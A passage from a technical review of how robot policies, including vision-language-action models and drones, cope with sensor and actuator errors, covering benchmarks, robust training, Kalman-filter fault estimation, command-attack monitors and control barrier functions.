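They also tested BYOVLA, a defence against distracting images. It finds the image regions the model is sensitive to and uses other large models to paint over the irrelevant ones. On π0, it raised success by an average of 4.0 points across the six image corruptions. Most of this came from a 22.3-point gain under dead pixels, while success under colour jitter and shifted images fell. Across the other 11 perturbations the average gain was zero, because small gains on instructions and environment offset a loss of 0.9 points on actions. On OpenVLA, BYOVLA also gained 7.1 points on altered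 instructions but again nothing on actions, since cleaning the image cannot correct a command that goes wrong after the model issues it. The extra models also make BYOVLA about 50 times slower, so an 11-second episode takes more than nine minutes.

### What a share of the range measures

Guo and colleagues conclude that action is the most fragile of the four groups. Their percentages do not establish this because, as noted earlier, equal shares of two ranges need not be comparable errors. Comparisons with images are even less reliable, because independent errors in an image's many thousands of pixels largely cancel when the network combines neighbouring pixels to recognise a bowl. A command has only a few numbers, and their errors are not averaged in this way. It is also unclear what 5% of an instruction would be.

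Even among action errors, an error's size as a share of the range does not predict how much harm it does. A bias of 0.03 did more damage than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation ten times as large. Robot arms of this kind usually receive commands as small movements, so a steady bias adds up to a full-size command after about 33 steps, whereas random errors partly cancel.

The complete failure at 0.1 is also hard to reconcile with other measurements. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of a different method with the same name, found that π0 still succeeded in 77.5% of runs under Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradual test by Guo and colleagues fits best with their uniform noise, which reduced success to 63.5% at 0.04. But uniform noise of at most 0.1, drawn afresh at each step, has a standard deviation of only 0.058, about a fifth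 of that of the Gaussian noise that reduced success to 31.4%. The figures would make sense if each uniform error lasted for many steps, but the published formula does not describe this.

A larger comparison produced a different ranking. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven newer models under 22 perturbations at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated runs. They reported the share of its undisturbed success that each model kept:

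| Group | Share of success kept, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| Proprioception | 54.0% |
| Vision | 55.4% |
| Language | 56.4% |
| Action | 60.8% |
| Environment | 73.8% |

Here action errors did less harm than errors in any of the three inputs. Delay was the most harmful action error, leaving 47.7% on average over delays of 1, 3 and 5 steps. Every model did worse as the delay grew, and at 5 steps none kept more than 44.5%. Dropped commands left 70.2%. The most harmful perturbation overall was a mask over part of the image (32.7%), followed by noise in the measured position of the gripper (39.1%), an observation error that no image defence would address.

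This ranking also depends on the chosen strengths, and part of the loss may come from the test set-up rather than the perturbations, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. Even the least harmful of the 22 perturbations reduced the models' success by more than a fifth on average, whereas π0 lost less than 2 points to changed lighting in the tests by Guo and colleagues. One model kept about 68% at all three strengths of motion blur, so stronger blur did no further harm.

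### Do mistakes compound?

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility to action errors with an argument from offline reinforcement learning. A model trained only on recordings learns what to do in the situations they contain. One wrong action can take the robot outside those situations, where further mistakes become likely. The researchers state that errors grow with the square of the task's length for such a model, but only in proportion to the length for one that learned by interaction and could practise corrections.

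The square comes from adding up the steps that a mistake spoils. Suppose the robot makes a first mistake with a small probability p at each of T steps and never recovers. A mistake at step t spoils every step from t to T, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about p·T²/2. If the robot instead recovers within c steps, the number is about c·p·T. With p = 0.001, T = 200 and c = 5, this gives 20 spoiled steps without recovery and 1 with it. Doubling T raises these to 80 and 2.

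Some evidence supports the first half of this account, that these models fail in unfamiliar situations. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started the simulated arm in slightly different poses, with no sensor or motor error, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. An action error mid-task can also leave the arm in a pose that the demonstrations don't contain. In the real trials described below, more demonstrations made π0 more robust, as one would expect if they covered more such poses.

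But compounding alone cannot explain why action errors would do more harm than observation errors, because a false image also leads to a wrong action, which takes the robot to the same unfamiliar places. Practice by interaction does not reliably help either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested RIPT-VLA, a pretrained model that had practised further by trial and error. It averaged 50.5% over three levels of Gaussian action noise, compared with 53.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA that learned only from recordings. The sum above is an upper limit on what can go wrong, so a particular model may do much better.

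### Training with errors at both ends

Guo and colleagues fine-tune an existing model on its usual recordings, adding two terms to the ordinary loss. Their method needs no simulator, unlike the joint adversarial training in the previous section.

For action errors, the computer looks for the change δ to the demonstrated chunk A that the network fits worst. It starts from a random δ and takes three steps, each in the direction that raises the flow-matching loss fastest, while keeping every component of δ within 0.03. The network then learns to fit both A and A + δ. The flow-matching loss stands in for failure, which nobody can measure on a single recorded step. Guo and colleagues checked this substitute and found that success under action errors rose from 44.5% to 53.3% as the worst-case loss fell from 0.069 to 0.024.

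This procedure changes the action in the recording but not the images that follow, which still show the result of the correct action. The network therefore gets no training on where a wrong action leads or how to recover from it. Guo and colleagues compare the procedure to label smoothing, a technique that discourages a network from being too confident in one exact answer.

For input errors, the network must produce the demonstrated chunk of actions even when the image or instruction has changed. Blurring the camera image, for example, does not move the bowl, so the right action stays the same. The computer also adds a small worst-case disturbance of at most 8 out of 255 to the pixels.

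Since there are many ways to alter an input, a *bandit rule* chooses one for each training step. The name comes from slot machines, whose players must divide their coins between machines that have paid well and machines they have hardly tried. The rule picks the perturbation with the highest value of

r + √(ln n / nᵢ)

where r is the recent increase in loss that the perturbation caused (rescaled), n is the number of training steps so far and nᵢ is how often the rule has picked this perturbation. At step 1,000, a perturbation with r = 1 and 400 previous picks scores 1.13. One with r = 0.5 and only 10 picks scores 1.33, so the rule tries it again before dismissing it. Without this rule, average success over the 17 perturbations was 7.3 points lower.

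### What each half of the training protects

The full method raised π0's average success rate over the 17 perturbations from 62.6% to 76.6%, and OpenVLA's from 34.4% to 47.6%. Guo and colleagues also trained versions of π0 with only one of the two added terms, which amounts to a cross-test. The averages below come from their results for each perturbation.

| Training of π0 | No error | Five action errors | Six observation errors |
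|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 44.5% | 62.6% |
| Action term only | 96.0% | 52.8% | 62.0% |
| Input term only | 94.9% | 48.5% | 87.0% |
| Both terms | 95.5% | 53.3% | 90.0% |

Guo and colleagues infer that training for robustness to one group of errors can improve robustness to others. The averages support this for input training but not for action training. Input training raised average success under action errors by 4.0 points, mostly through a 14-point gain under the constant bias. A biased arm drifts into places from which the scene looks unusual, and a network trained on shifted and rotated images may cope better there. Action training lowered average success under observation errors by 0.6 points. Success rose by 20 points with dead pixels but fell under colour jitter, rotation and shift.

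This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, which requires a limit on how sharply the action changes with the observation. The action term sets no such limit for images.

The gain on observation errors comes partly from training on similar errors, since the bandit rule draws its perturbations from the same families as the test. External force is a fairer test of how the method handles unfamiliar errors, and the full method gained 3.7 points on it, from 37.1% to 40.8%. The gain on action errors is small but stable. Halving or doubling the limit on δ changed average success under these errors by at most 1.5 points.

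Guo and colleagues then applied one random input perturbation and one random output perturbation together. The full method's success rate was 14.5 percentage points higher than ordinary π0's and 10.4 points higher than BYOVLA's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain over π0 is almost the same as under single perturbations. Not every pair combines observation noise with actuation disturbance, because the input perturbation may be a reworded instruction. A gain over another model also does not show whether the two errors interact.

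### Trials on a real arm

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Fairino FR5, an industrial arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. They trained each model on 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as picking up a bowl or putting bread on a plate. Without perturbations, all the models succeeded every time. To create action errors, they altered the motor calibration and interfered with the serial link that carries the commands. They corrupted the images in software, as in simulation, and changed the lighting and the objects on the table. They also passed spoken instructions through a speech recogniser. They did not apply external forces, which could have damaged the arm.

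Each model faced each of the four groups ten times per task, or 160 runs in all. The full method beat ordinary π0 by 65.6 points, which corresponds to 105 of the 160 runs. This is far more than in simulation, and Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of demonstrations. A further test on the first task, with 40 runs per entry, supports them:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary π0 | Full method |
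|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

With 100 demonstrations, the gap is still 30 percentage points, or 12 runs out of 40. The real-world trials applied only one group of perturbations at a time, so they are little evidence of what happens when the groups are combined.

### Benchmarks and defences that alter only the inputs

Most other work on these models does not test motor errors. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 tasks with changes to the camera position, image quality, lighting, background, object layout, instruction and starting pose of the arm, but no errors in the motor commands. Fei and colleagues found that the models performed worst when the camera position or starting pose changed. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate to 15.8%, while adding image noise reduced it to 79.4%.

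A model can also appear robust in these tests because it ignores an input. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only 15.6 points when instructions were reworded, and on one of the four LIBERO task sets it hardly changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero and the arm tended to fetch the original object. In control terms, the model has almost no gain on its instructions, which limits the harm from a false instruction but also the benefit of a correct one.

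Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with an altered starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As in the work of Guo and colleagues, training improved the handling of unusual images far more than the handling of unusual arm positions.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, likewise perturb only the inputs, with 12 alterations of the text and 16 of the images. They argue that ordinary and corrupted inputs pull the training in opposite directions, since precise work requires attention to fine detail and corrupted images reward ignoring it. Their method therefore separates the two. The model first trains on increasingly severe corruptions, of the text and then of the images, and afterwards on clean recordings to regain its precision. The gains depend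 on whether the corruption appeared in training:

| Model | Gain on corruptions seen in training | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.6 points | 7.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5 points | 13.8 points |
| π0 | 16.5 points | 5.6 points |

π0 loses about two thirds of the benefit when the corruption is new. The conflict that Xie and colleagues describe may also be mild in practice, because when Guo and colleagues trained on ordinary and altered inputs together, success without disturbances fell by only half a point.

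Other defences from 2026 are similarly narrow. *StableVLA* (2026) tests robustness on a standard set of image corruptions, and *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) repairs images before the model receives them. The term "action perturbations" can mislead, because Morgan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Colosseum V2* for changes in object properties and starting conditions rather than errors in the delivered action.

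### Both errors in the same run

Few published tests appear to corrupt both the observations and the actions of these models in the same run. In the most informative one, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rotated the camera images and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the commands, first separately and then together. Each success rate is based on about 2,000 runs, 50 for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks.

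The table compares the measured joint result with the result expected if the two losses were additive. The undisturbed success rates come from Fei and colleagues, who tested models of the same names on the same tasks.

| Model | No error | Rotated images | Action noise | Both, if losses add | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 41.6% | 53.6% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 49.5% | 77.5% | 32.8% | 45.9% |
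| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 75.1% | 87.4% | 65.4% | 69.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 79.0% | 84.7% | 66.2% | 78.2% |

OpenVLA's success rate fell about 8 points more under both errors together than the sum of its losses under each error alone. The other three models lost less than the sum. One reason is that a run can fail only once, so if both errors defeat the same difficult tasks, adding the losses counts those failures twice. OpenVLA had the lowest success rate under each error alone, and many of its remaining successes were probably close to failure. These comparisons depend on the borrowed undisturbed success rates in the first column, but small errors in those rates would not reverse them. OpenVLA's excess would vanish only if its undisturbed success rate had been above 84%, and π0's loss would exceed the sum only if its undisturbed rate had been below 81%.

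Pairs of input errors seem to combine less favourably than the rotated images and action noise did. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of perturbations from their own list, with 2,000 runs for each pair. The model consistently kept a smaller share of its success under both perturbations than the product of the shares it kept under each. For the rotated images and action noise, the same multiplication predicts 67.6% success, slightly below the measured 69.5%.

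Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model against both errors, by letting it practise in simulation. One penalty limits how sharply the actions change with the observations, and another limits how far the policy moves in each training update. They derive a bound on the loss of reward in which the two errors add, much as in the bound of the previous section:

loss ≤ C·(initial error + total change during training + λ·e + σ·√n)

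Here λ is the policy's gain, e is the largest observation error, σ is the standard deviation of the action noise and n is the number of action components. The first penalty reduces λ and the second reduces the total change, but neither affects the last term, the action noise. C may also be very large, because it allows for errors that grow at every step. If they grow by 5% a step, C contains a factor of about 17,000 after 200 steps.

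Under action noise alone, the trained model averaged 54.8%, barely above OpenVLA-OFT's 53.5%. Under both errors it reached 78.7%, or 82.1% when the noise in training grew with the model's success. RIPT-VLA, which practises without the two penalties, reached 78.2%, so most of the advantage over models trained only on recordings seems to come from practice. These joint figures all come from one pair of errors, in which the action noise averages zero. The joint test did not include a constant bias, which harmed π0 the most of the five action errors that Guo and colleagues tried.

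## Can a robot correct both errors while it runs?

While it runs, a robot can estimate a sensor error and subtract it from its readings, or estimate a motor error and subtract it from its commands. With a single sensor, however, it often cannot distinguish between the two errors. If it corrects the wrong one, it can end up further from its target than if it had made no correction.

### Weighing the model against the measurement

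Most such estimators build on the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Take the hovering drone again, with disturbance variance W and sensor noise variance V. The filter repeats two steps:

- *Predict*: add the last command to the last position estimate. The variance of the estimate grows from P to M = P + W.
- *Correct*: new estimate = prediction + K·(reading − prediction), where K = M/(M + V). The variance shrinks to (1 − K)·M.

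K is the weight given to the measurement. If the prediction is 2 metres with a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 3 metres with a variance of 4, then K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.2 metres. The new estimate has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the sensor reading.

When W and V are both 1, K settles at 0.618, which was also the best gain for this drone. If each command is set to cancel the drone's whole estimated displacement, the predicted position is always on the mark. The next estimate is then K times the reading, and the next command is −K times the reading.

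The designer has to supply W and V, whose true values here are both 1. The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong W.

| Assumed W | K | Position variance, as the filter calculates it | True position variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.11 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 101 | 1.98 |

With W set too low, the drone is typically 2.4 metres from the mark, while the filter calculates a typical distance of 0.3 metres. Setting W too high reduces accuracy much less, but it weakens any check that rejects readings far from the prediction. If the limit is three standard deviations, the filter in the last row accepts a reading that is 30 metres off, while the filter in the first row would at first reject more than a fifth of its accurate readings.

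### Estimating a constant disturbance

The filter assumes that errors average zero and that each is independent of the last, which is not true of a worn motor's errors. If the motors add a constant 0.5 metres per step, the drone with K = 0.618 settles 0.81 metres from the mark, and the filter's variance does not reflect this offset.

The usual remedy is to estimate the disturbance as one more unknown. The filter adds its current estimate of the disturbance to each prediction, then changes that estimate by L·(reading − prediction) after each reading, where L is a small number. The controller subtracts the estimated disturbance from its command. For the hovering drone, the command becomes −K times the latest reading, minus L times the sum of all readings so far. The sum is the integral term from the first section, which cannot correct a sensor bias.

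It also lets in more noise. With L = 0.1 and K unchanged, the effect of a new motor bias soon shrinks by about a fifth with each step, but the position variance rises from 1.62 to 1.84. An estimator can also reduce the loop's stability margin (see *Why can the two errors not be handled separately?*).

### Two faults with the same readings

Consider a machine that drifts back towards zero on its own, with a possible motor bias d and a possible sensor bias b:

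- x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) + d
- y(t) = x(t) + b

Suppose first that the motor is healthy and the sensor reads 1 too high. Substituting x = y − 1 gives

y(t+1) = 0.9·(y(t) − 1) + u(t) + 1 = 0.9·y(t) + u(t) + 0.1.

Suppose instead that the sensor works correctly and the motor bias is 0.1. The readings then obey y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + u(t) + 0.1, which is the same equation as before. The two faults therefore produce the same readings under any sequence of commands, apart from a difference at the start.

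That difference shrinks over time. If the machine starts at zero and receives no commands, the faulty sensor reads 1 from the first step, while the faulty motor produces readings of 0, 0.1, 0.19, 0.27 and so on, approaching 1. The gap shrinks by 10% each step and falls below 0.1 after 22 steps. Sensor noise can hide the difference sooner, and a bias that builds up gradually may never produce a clear gap.

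The next table gives the true position at which the machine settles under a controller with a gain of 0.5.

| Actual fault | No correction | Correction for a motor bias | Correction for a sensor bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 1 too high | −0.83 | −1 | 0 |
| Motor adds 0.1 per step | +0.17 | 0 | +1 |

Correcting for a motor fault when the sensor is at fault brings the reading to zero but leaves the machine off by 1, slightly worse than before. Correcting for a sensor fault when the motor is at fault does more harm, raising the error from 0.17 to 1. In both cases the estimated position is zero and every reading matches its prediction, so the mistake can't be detected from the log.

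The hovering drone is harder still because nothing pulls it back towards the mark. Its factor is 1 instead of 0.9, and the motor bias that would imitate a constant sensor bias is zero, so the sensor bias can't be detected from the readings once it has set in.

### What separates the two faults

If a second sensor gives the true position, the two readings differ by 1 under the sensor fault and agree under the motor fault. The second sensor has to be reliable, because a disagreement between two unreliable sensors does not show which one is wrong. It must also fail independently of the first, which may not happen if both run on the same weak battery.

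A test motion can help distinguish faults that change with the command or the robot's heading, though no motion separates the two constant biases above. At a steady command of −1, a motor that delivers only 90% also leaves an unexplained +0.1 per step. Doubling the command doubles this discrepancy, whereas one caused by a sensor bias stays at 0.1. Turning the drone round can help too, because a push from an unevenly worn rotor turns with the drone, while an error in the satellite position does not. Lost thrust and a wrong sensor scale still cannot be separated in this example, because the readings depend only on the product of the two.

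*Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration* (Blaha, Smeur and colleagues, 2024) uses a more drastic test motion. In earlier work, the team threw a drone 4 metres into the air, and it identified its motors in time to recover to a hover. The 2024 paper extends the method to find each motor's thrust direction and the inertial sensor's position and orientation. Finding the position correctly takes two preliminary throws, each spinning the drone about a different axis, and 1 metre is high enough for both. The procedure therefore identifies properties of both the sensing and actuation channels, but it is a calibration before flight that few robots can repeat in the middle of a task.

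Motor speed measurements give the controller evidence that does not depend on the position sensor. *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (2021) uses them to check separately whether a motor reached its commanded speed and whether that speed had the expected effect on the drone. A Kalman filter combines motor speeds with gyroscope and accelerometer readings to estimate how much effectiveness each motor has lost, and a statistical test then identifies the faulty one. Motor speed alone would not reveal a broken propeller, which can spin at the right speed but produce too little thrust.

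A complete motor failure is easier to identify. *Nonlinear MPC with Motor Failure Identification and Recovery* (2020) tested this by switching off one motor of a six-rotor drone in flight. A filter that used only inertial readings identified the failed motor within 0.18 seconds in every experiment, and the drone recovered after losing at most 0.4 metres of height in hover and 0.6 metres while following commands. The alarm went off when a motor's estimated remaining strength plus three standard deviations fell below one half. This method depends on reliable inertial sensors and accurate figures for the motors and the drone's inertia.

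A known physical limit on motor error can help distinguish sensor faults from motor faults. If the motors can never be wrong by more than 0.2 per step, a sudden sensor bias of 1 is identifiable because the motors couldn't make the reading jump by 1 in a single step. A motor bias of 0.2 shifts the uncontrolled machine's reading by at most 2, so any larger steady shift can't be due to a motor fault either. But this check misses slow drift, because a sensor bias that grows to 1 by 0.1 per step never exceeds the limit (accidents that began with a sensing fault appear in *What has happened on real vehicles?*).

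### Estimating faults in sensors and motors together

Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, designed an estimator for simultaneous sensor and motor faults on a simulated quadcopter. The drone measures its height and three angles. The estimator treats up to four faults as extra unknowns and updates its estimates of them as in the hovering example. The mix of sensor and motor faults depends on the scenario. The estimator then subtracts the estimated sensor faults from the readings and the estimated motor faults from the commands. A neural network trained without faults controls the drone's heading, and conventional controllers handle height, roll and pitch.

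Wafi proves that the estimation error converges to zero if the faults are constant and nothing else disturbs the drone. Otherwise, the error stays within a limit proportional to the sum of the disturbance and the change in the faults per step. This limit can be much larger than the sum itself. For example, if the error would shrink by 5% per step on its own, a sum of 0.01 per step can build up to an error of 0.2.

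The proof requires that the faults be distinguishable. For a machine with n states and r faults, a necessary condition is that the matrix

[ A − I, E_a, 0 ; C, 0, E_s ]

has rank n + r, where the semicolon separates its two rows of blocks. A describes how the states evolve and C how the sensors read them. E_a and E_s show where the motor and sensor faults enter. In plain terms, no steady combination of states and faults may leave every reading unchanged. The machine in the previous example fails. Raising its position by 1 and its motor bias by 0.1 while lowering its sensor bias by 1 changes no reading. It passes once a trusted second sensor is added. The condition also implies that an estimator cannot separate more constant faults than it has measurements.

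Wafi's own hover model fails the condition for any constant bias in its four readings. A drone needs the same thrust to hover at 5 metres as at 6, so nothing in the model distinguishes a true height of 6 metres from a true height of 5 metres with a reading 1 metre too high. On a real drone, sideways drift would expose a false tilt reading, but the model leaves out sideways motion. An estimator can still attribute a sudden jump in a reading to the sensor by assuming that the drone has not moved. Any gust it does not account for may then leave a lasting error, which a short, calm simulation might not expose. The convergence proof therefore covers the motor faults far better than the sensor faults.

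The simulated drone in *Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadcopters Under Actuator and Sensor Faults* (Okada, Morais and colleagues, 2024) has more measurements, twelve in all, covering position, velocity, angle and rotation rate. Each of its four motors can lose some of its effectiveness and each measurement can acquire an offset, which makes sixteen possible faults. While the commands hold steady, twelve measurements cannot distinguish sixteen constant faults. Motor faults are easier to identify when the commands change, because the effect of lost thrust grows and shrinks with the command.

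The study compared the standard Kalman filter with two versions for nonlinear machines. The extended filter linearises the model around the current estimate, while the unscented filter passes a set of sample states through the full model. The study also tried versions that split the calculation into three stages to save computing time, and versions that adjust their assumptions about the noise as they run. Okada and colleagues report that the adaptive filter in particular could improve the fault estimates. When the controller received the fault estimates, the drone stayed stable under faults that had previously made it unstable.

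### Correctors for a single channel

Several recent methods correct more complicated errors than a constant bias, but each concentrates on one side of the loop.

Torshizi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Neural Moving Horizon Estimation for Robust Quadrotor Control in Varying Conditions*, estimate the force and torque of wind on a small drone. A moving-horizon estimator keeps a window of recent readings and looks for the history of states and disturbances that explains them at the lowest cost:

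cost = P·(change to the earlier estimate)² + R·(mismatch with the readings)² + Q·(size of the disturbance)²

Each term is a weighted sum, and the last two are taken over the whole window. R and Q play the same role as V and W in the Kalman filter, and wrong weights can likewise bias the result. Here neural networks set the weights, with different networks for different winds.

The researchers flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, through wind from household fans in three layouts. With three networks, its average tracking error was 14.9% lower than with an ordinary Kalman filter and a controller that ignored the wind. About four fifths of that gain came from one of the nine tests, hovering in the first layout. Using three networks instead of one reduced the average error by only 4.9%, but it reduced the largest deviation on the two moving courses by 20.3%. Switching between networks helped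 most when the wind changed abruptly.

Torshizi and colleagues injected no sensor faults. Their training also would not penalise a sensor bias, because it compares the planned path with the estimated position, which a biased sensor could place exactly on the path even when the true position is off it.

Adaptive control, which adjusts a controller's corrections during operation, makes the same kind of estimate more directly. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FLOAT Drone for Physical Interaction*, applied a version called L1 adaptive control to a drone with two stacked rotors and movable vanes in their airflow. The controller predicts the drone's velocity from its commands and converts any mismatch with the measured velocity into an equivalent force. It smooths this estimate with a low-pass filter and commands the opposite force.

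The smoothing limits the harm from sensor noise. If the estimate updates at the controller's rate, 100 times a second, an error of 0.1 metres per second in a velocity reading looks like an acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared. For this 1.85-kilogram drone, that corresponds to a force slightly greater than its weight. Heavier smoothing suppresses these false forces, but it also makes the drone respond later to real ones.

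In flight, the method handled motor-side disturbances well. When a magnet suddenly attached a 200-gram load, the drone failed under both controllers that lacked adaptation. With adaptation and a detailed model of its rotors and vanes, its height error never exceeded 35 millimetres. In a two-minute hover with a slowly changing mismatch between the motors and their model, adaptation cut the average height error from 55 to 3 millimetres. An indoor motion-capture system supplied accurate positions throughout, and Lin and colleagues did not disturb the sensors. The estimated force combines the effects of payload, air currents, contact and motor error, so the controller can cancel their total without identifying the cause.

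*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ACO-MoE, a system that corrects observation errors by repairing camera images before the policy receives them. It contains several repair networks and a small router that chooses one for each image. In simulation it also blanks out the background, which contributed more to the result than repairing colours and detail. The tests switched between seven corruptions during a run, including rain, blur and low light. Corruption lowered a controller's average score from 769 to 562, and ACO-MoE raised it to 730.

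Fang and colleagues then used the repair networks with π0.5, a successor to the π0 model of the previous section, on a real arm:

| Camera condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

The repair adds about 1% to the model's computing time. The blur was artificial and of a kind the repair networks had trained on, but the dim room was real. These trials disturbed only the images, and the simulated benchmark leaves the robot's dynamics unchanged.

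*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) addresses commands that an attacker changes after the policy issues them. A small neural network, the monitor, sits between the policy and the motors. It receives the possibly altered command, a prediction of the drone's next state, and a summary of the drone's last 80 states and its own recent commands. From these it calculates the command that the policy probably intended. In training, a "teacher" version receives the details of each attack, and a "student" version learns to reproduce the teacher's corrections without them.

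In simulation, the system completed an average of 95% of missions without a crash when the attack changed one of four commands. With all four changed at once, it completed 67% and crashed in 10%. ARMOR, an earlier defence against false sensor readings, completed 50% with one command changed and none with all four changed. These scores do not show how well a defence trained only on sensor errors handles action attacks, because Salehi and Pattabiraman had also trained ARMOR on action attacks. When their own system was trained only on attacks against the pitch command, it completed 77% of missions under attacks on the other three.

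Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude sensor attacks from their study, but their monitor depends on a correct history of the drone's states. If that history were false, the monitor could replace a correct command with a wrong one, much as the simple estimator corrected a healthy motor. An attacker who controls both the commands and the measurements can defeat monitors that compare the two.

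## Can safety be guaranteed when both errors are bounded?

A controller can guarantee that a robot stays out of danger despite both errors if each error has a known limit and the controller allows for both limits at once. The mathematics is well developed, but the limits are harder to find, especially for a robot that estimates its position from camera images. Safety requires more than a stability margin (see *Why can the two errors not be handled separately?*), because a stable robot can still hit something before it settles.

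### A robot approaching a wall

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The robot must then obey the rule

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

so it has to approach the edge more and more slowly, and may not cross it. A *safety filter* checks every command against this rule. If a command would break it, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does not. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, examined how well the rule holds up when the model of the robot's motion is wrong.

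Suppose a robot is at distance x from a wall. It commands a velocity u, and its motors add an error d of at most 0.1 metres per second, so dx/dt = u + d. Its distance reading is off by at most 0.2 metres. With h = x and α = 1 per second, the rule is dx/dt ≥ −x, so a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second.

The filter knows only the reading. The true distance may be as small as the reading minus 0.2, so dx/dt must be at least −(reading − 0.2). The motors may also push the robot towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second, which the command has to offset:

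u ≥ −(reading − 0.2) + 0.1

At a reading of 1 metre, this lowers the permitted approach speed from 1 to 0.7 metres per second.

Suppose the policy always drives at the wall as fast as the filter allows. In the worst case, the sensor always reads 0.2 metres too far and the motors always add 0.1 metres per second towards the wall. A filter with a margin only for sensing error permits u = −(x + 0.2 − 0.2) = −x. The robot then moves at dx/dt = −x − 0.1, which is zero only at x = −0.1, inside the wall. The table shows where the robot ends up with each margin.

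| Margin in the filter | Both errors at their worst | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 m inside the wall | At the wall |
| Sensing only | 0.1 m inside | 0.2 m short of it |
| Actuation only | 0.2 m inside | 0.1 m short |
| Both | At the wall | 0.3 m short |

A real robot would hit the wall at 0.1 metres per second with the sensing margin alone, and at 0.2 with the actuation margin alone. Each margin removes exactly the intrusion caused by its own error, because this example is linear and the errors add.

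Having both margins keeps the robot safe, but it loses 0.3 metres of space when no error occurs and 0.6 metres when both errors point away from the wall. In tight places, the margins can rule out every command. Suppose a robot half a metre wide stands in the middle of a doorway 1 metre wide, with 0.25 metres of clearance on each side. With accurate readings, the margins for the left wall require it to move right at 0.05 metres per second or more, and those for the right wall require it to move left at least as fast, so no command satisfies both.

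A larger α reduces only part of the standoff. The standoff without errors is 0.2 + 0.1/α metres, so raising α to 5 reduces it to 0.22 metres. The 0.2 metres due to sensing error remains, for the same reason that a biased position sensor displaced the hovering drone equally at every gain. The larger α also permits an approach at 5 metres per second from 1 metre away, which requires strong brakes and little delay.

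### Where the margins come from

For sensing errors, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply the rule to the estimated state and subtract a margin:

(rate of change of h at the estimate) − ε·(a + b·|u|) ≥ −α·h(estimate)

Here ε is the largest possible estimation error, and the constants a and b limit how fast the terms of the rule can change from one state to the next. For the wall, a is 1 and b is 0, so the margin is the 0.2 metres derived above. The constant b matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, the direction of a drone's thrust depends on its tilt, so an error in the estimated tilt does more harm at higher thrust.

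If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. For each state, Dean and colleagues derive the largest error at which a safe command is guaranteed to exist. Engineers can use this bound to see where the perception system has to be most accurate. They add that designers often let the filter violate the condition at a penalty so that it still returns a command, but this gives up the strict guarantee.

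In a simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance, the pitch reading was off by a constant 0.2. An ordinary filter let the machine leave the safe set of angles and rotation rates, while the robust filter kept it inside. The simulation included no error in the motors or in the model of the machine's motion.

For actuation errors, Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the controller knows the true state x and commands k(x), but the machine receives k(x) + d, where d is the disturbance. They call a set of states *input-to-state safe* if the machine always stays within a slightly larger set, whose extra size depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. Under the rule above, dividing an allowance for the disturbance by α gives the extra size. For the wall, this is 0.1/1 = 0.1 metres,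 which is how far the robot intrudes when the filter has no actuation margin and the sensor is perfect. Moving the barrier 0.1 metres out from the wall then keeps the robot off it.

Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²·u, with x ≤ 2 as the safe set.

The command u = 0 is safe without disturbances, because x then shrinks towards zero. But if the machine starts at x = 2 and receives a constant disturbance of 1, x grows to infinity in about 0.7 seconds. Changing the command to u = −x² guarantees that x never exceeds 2.25 under disturbances of up to 1. The filter therefore needs to correct most strongly where a disturbance has the most effect.

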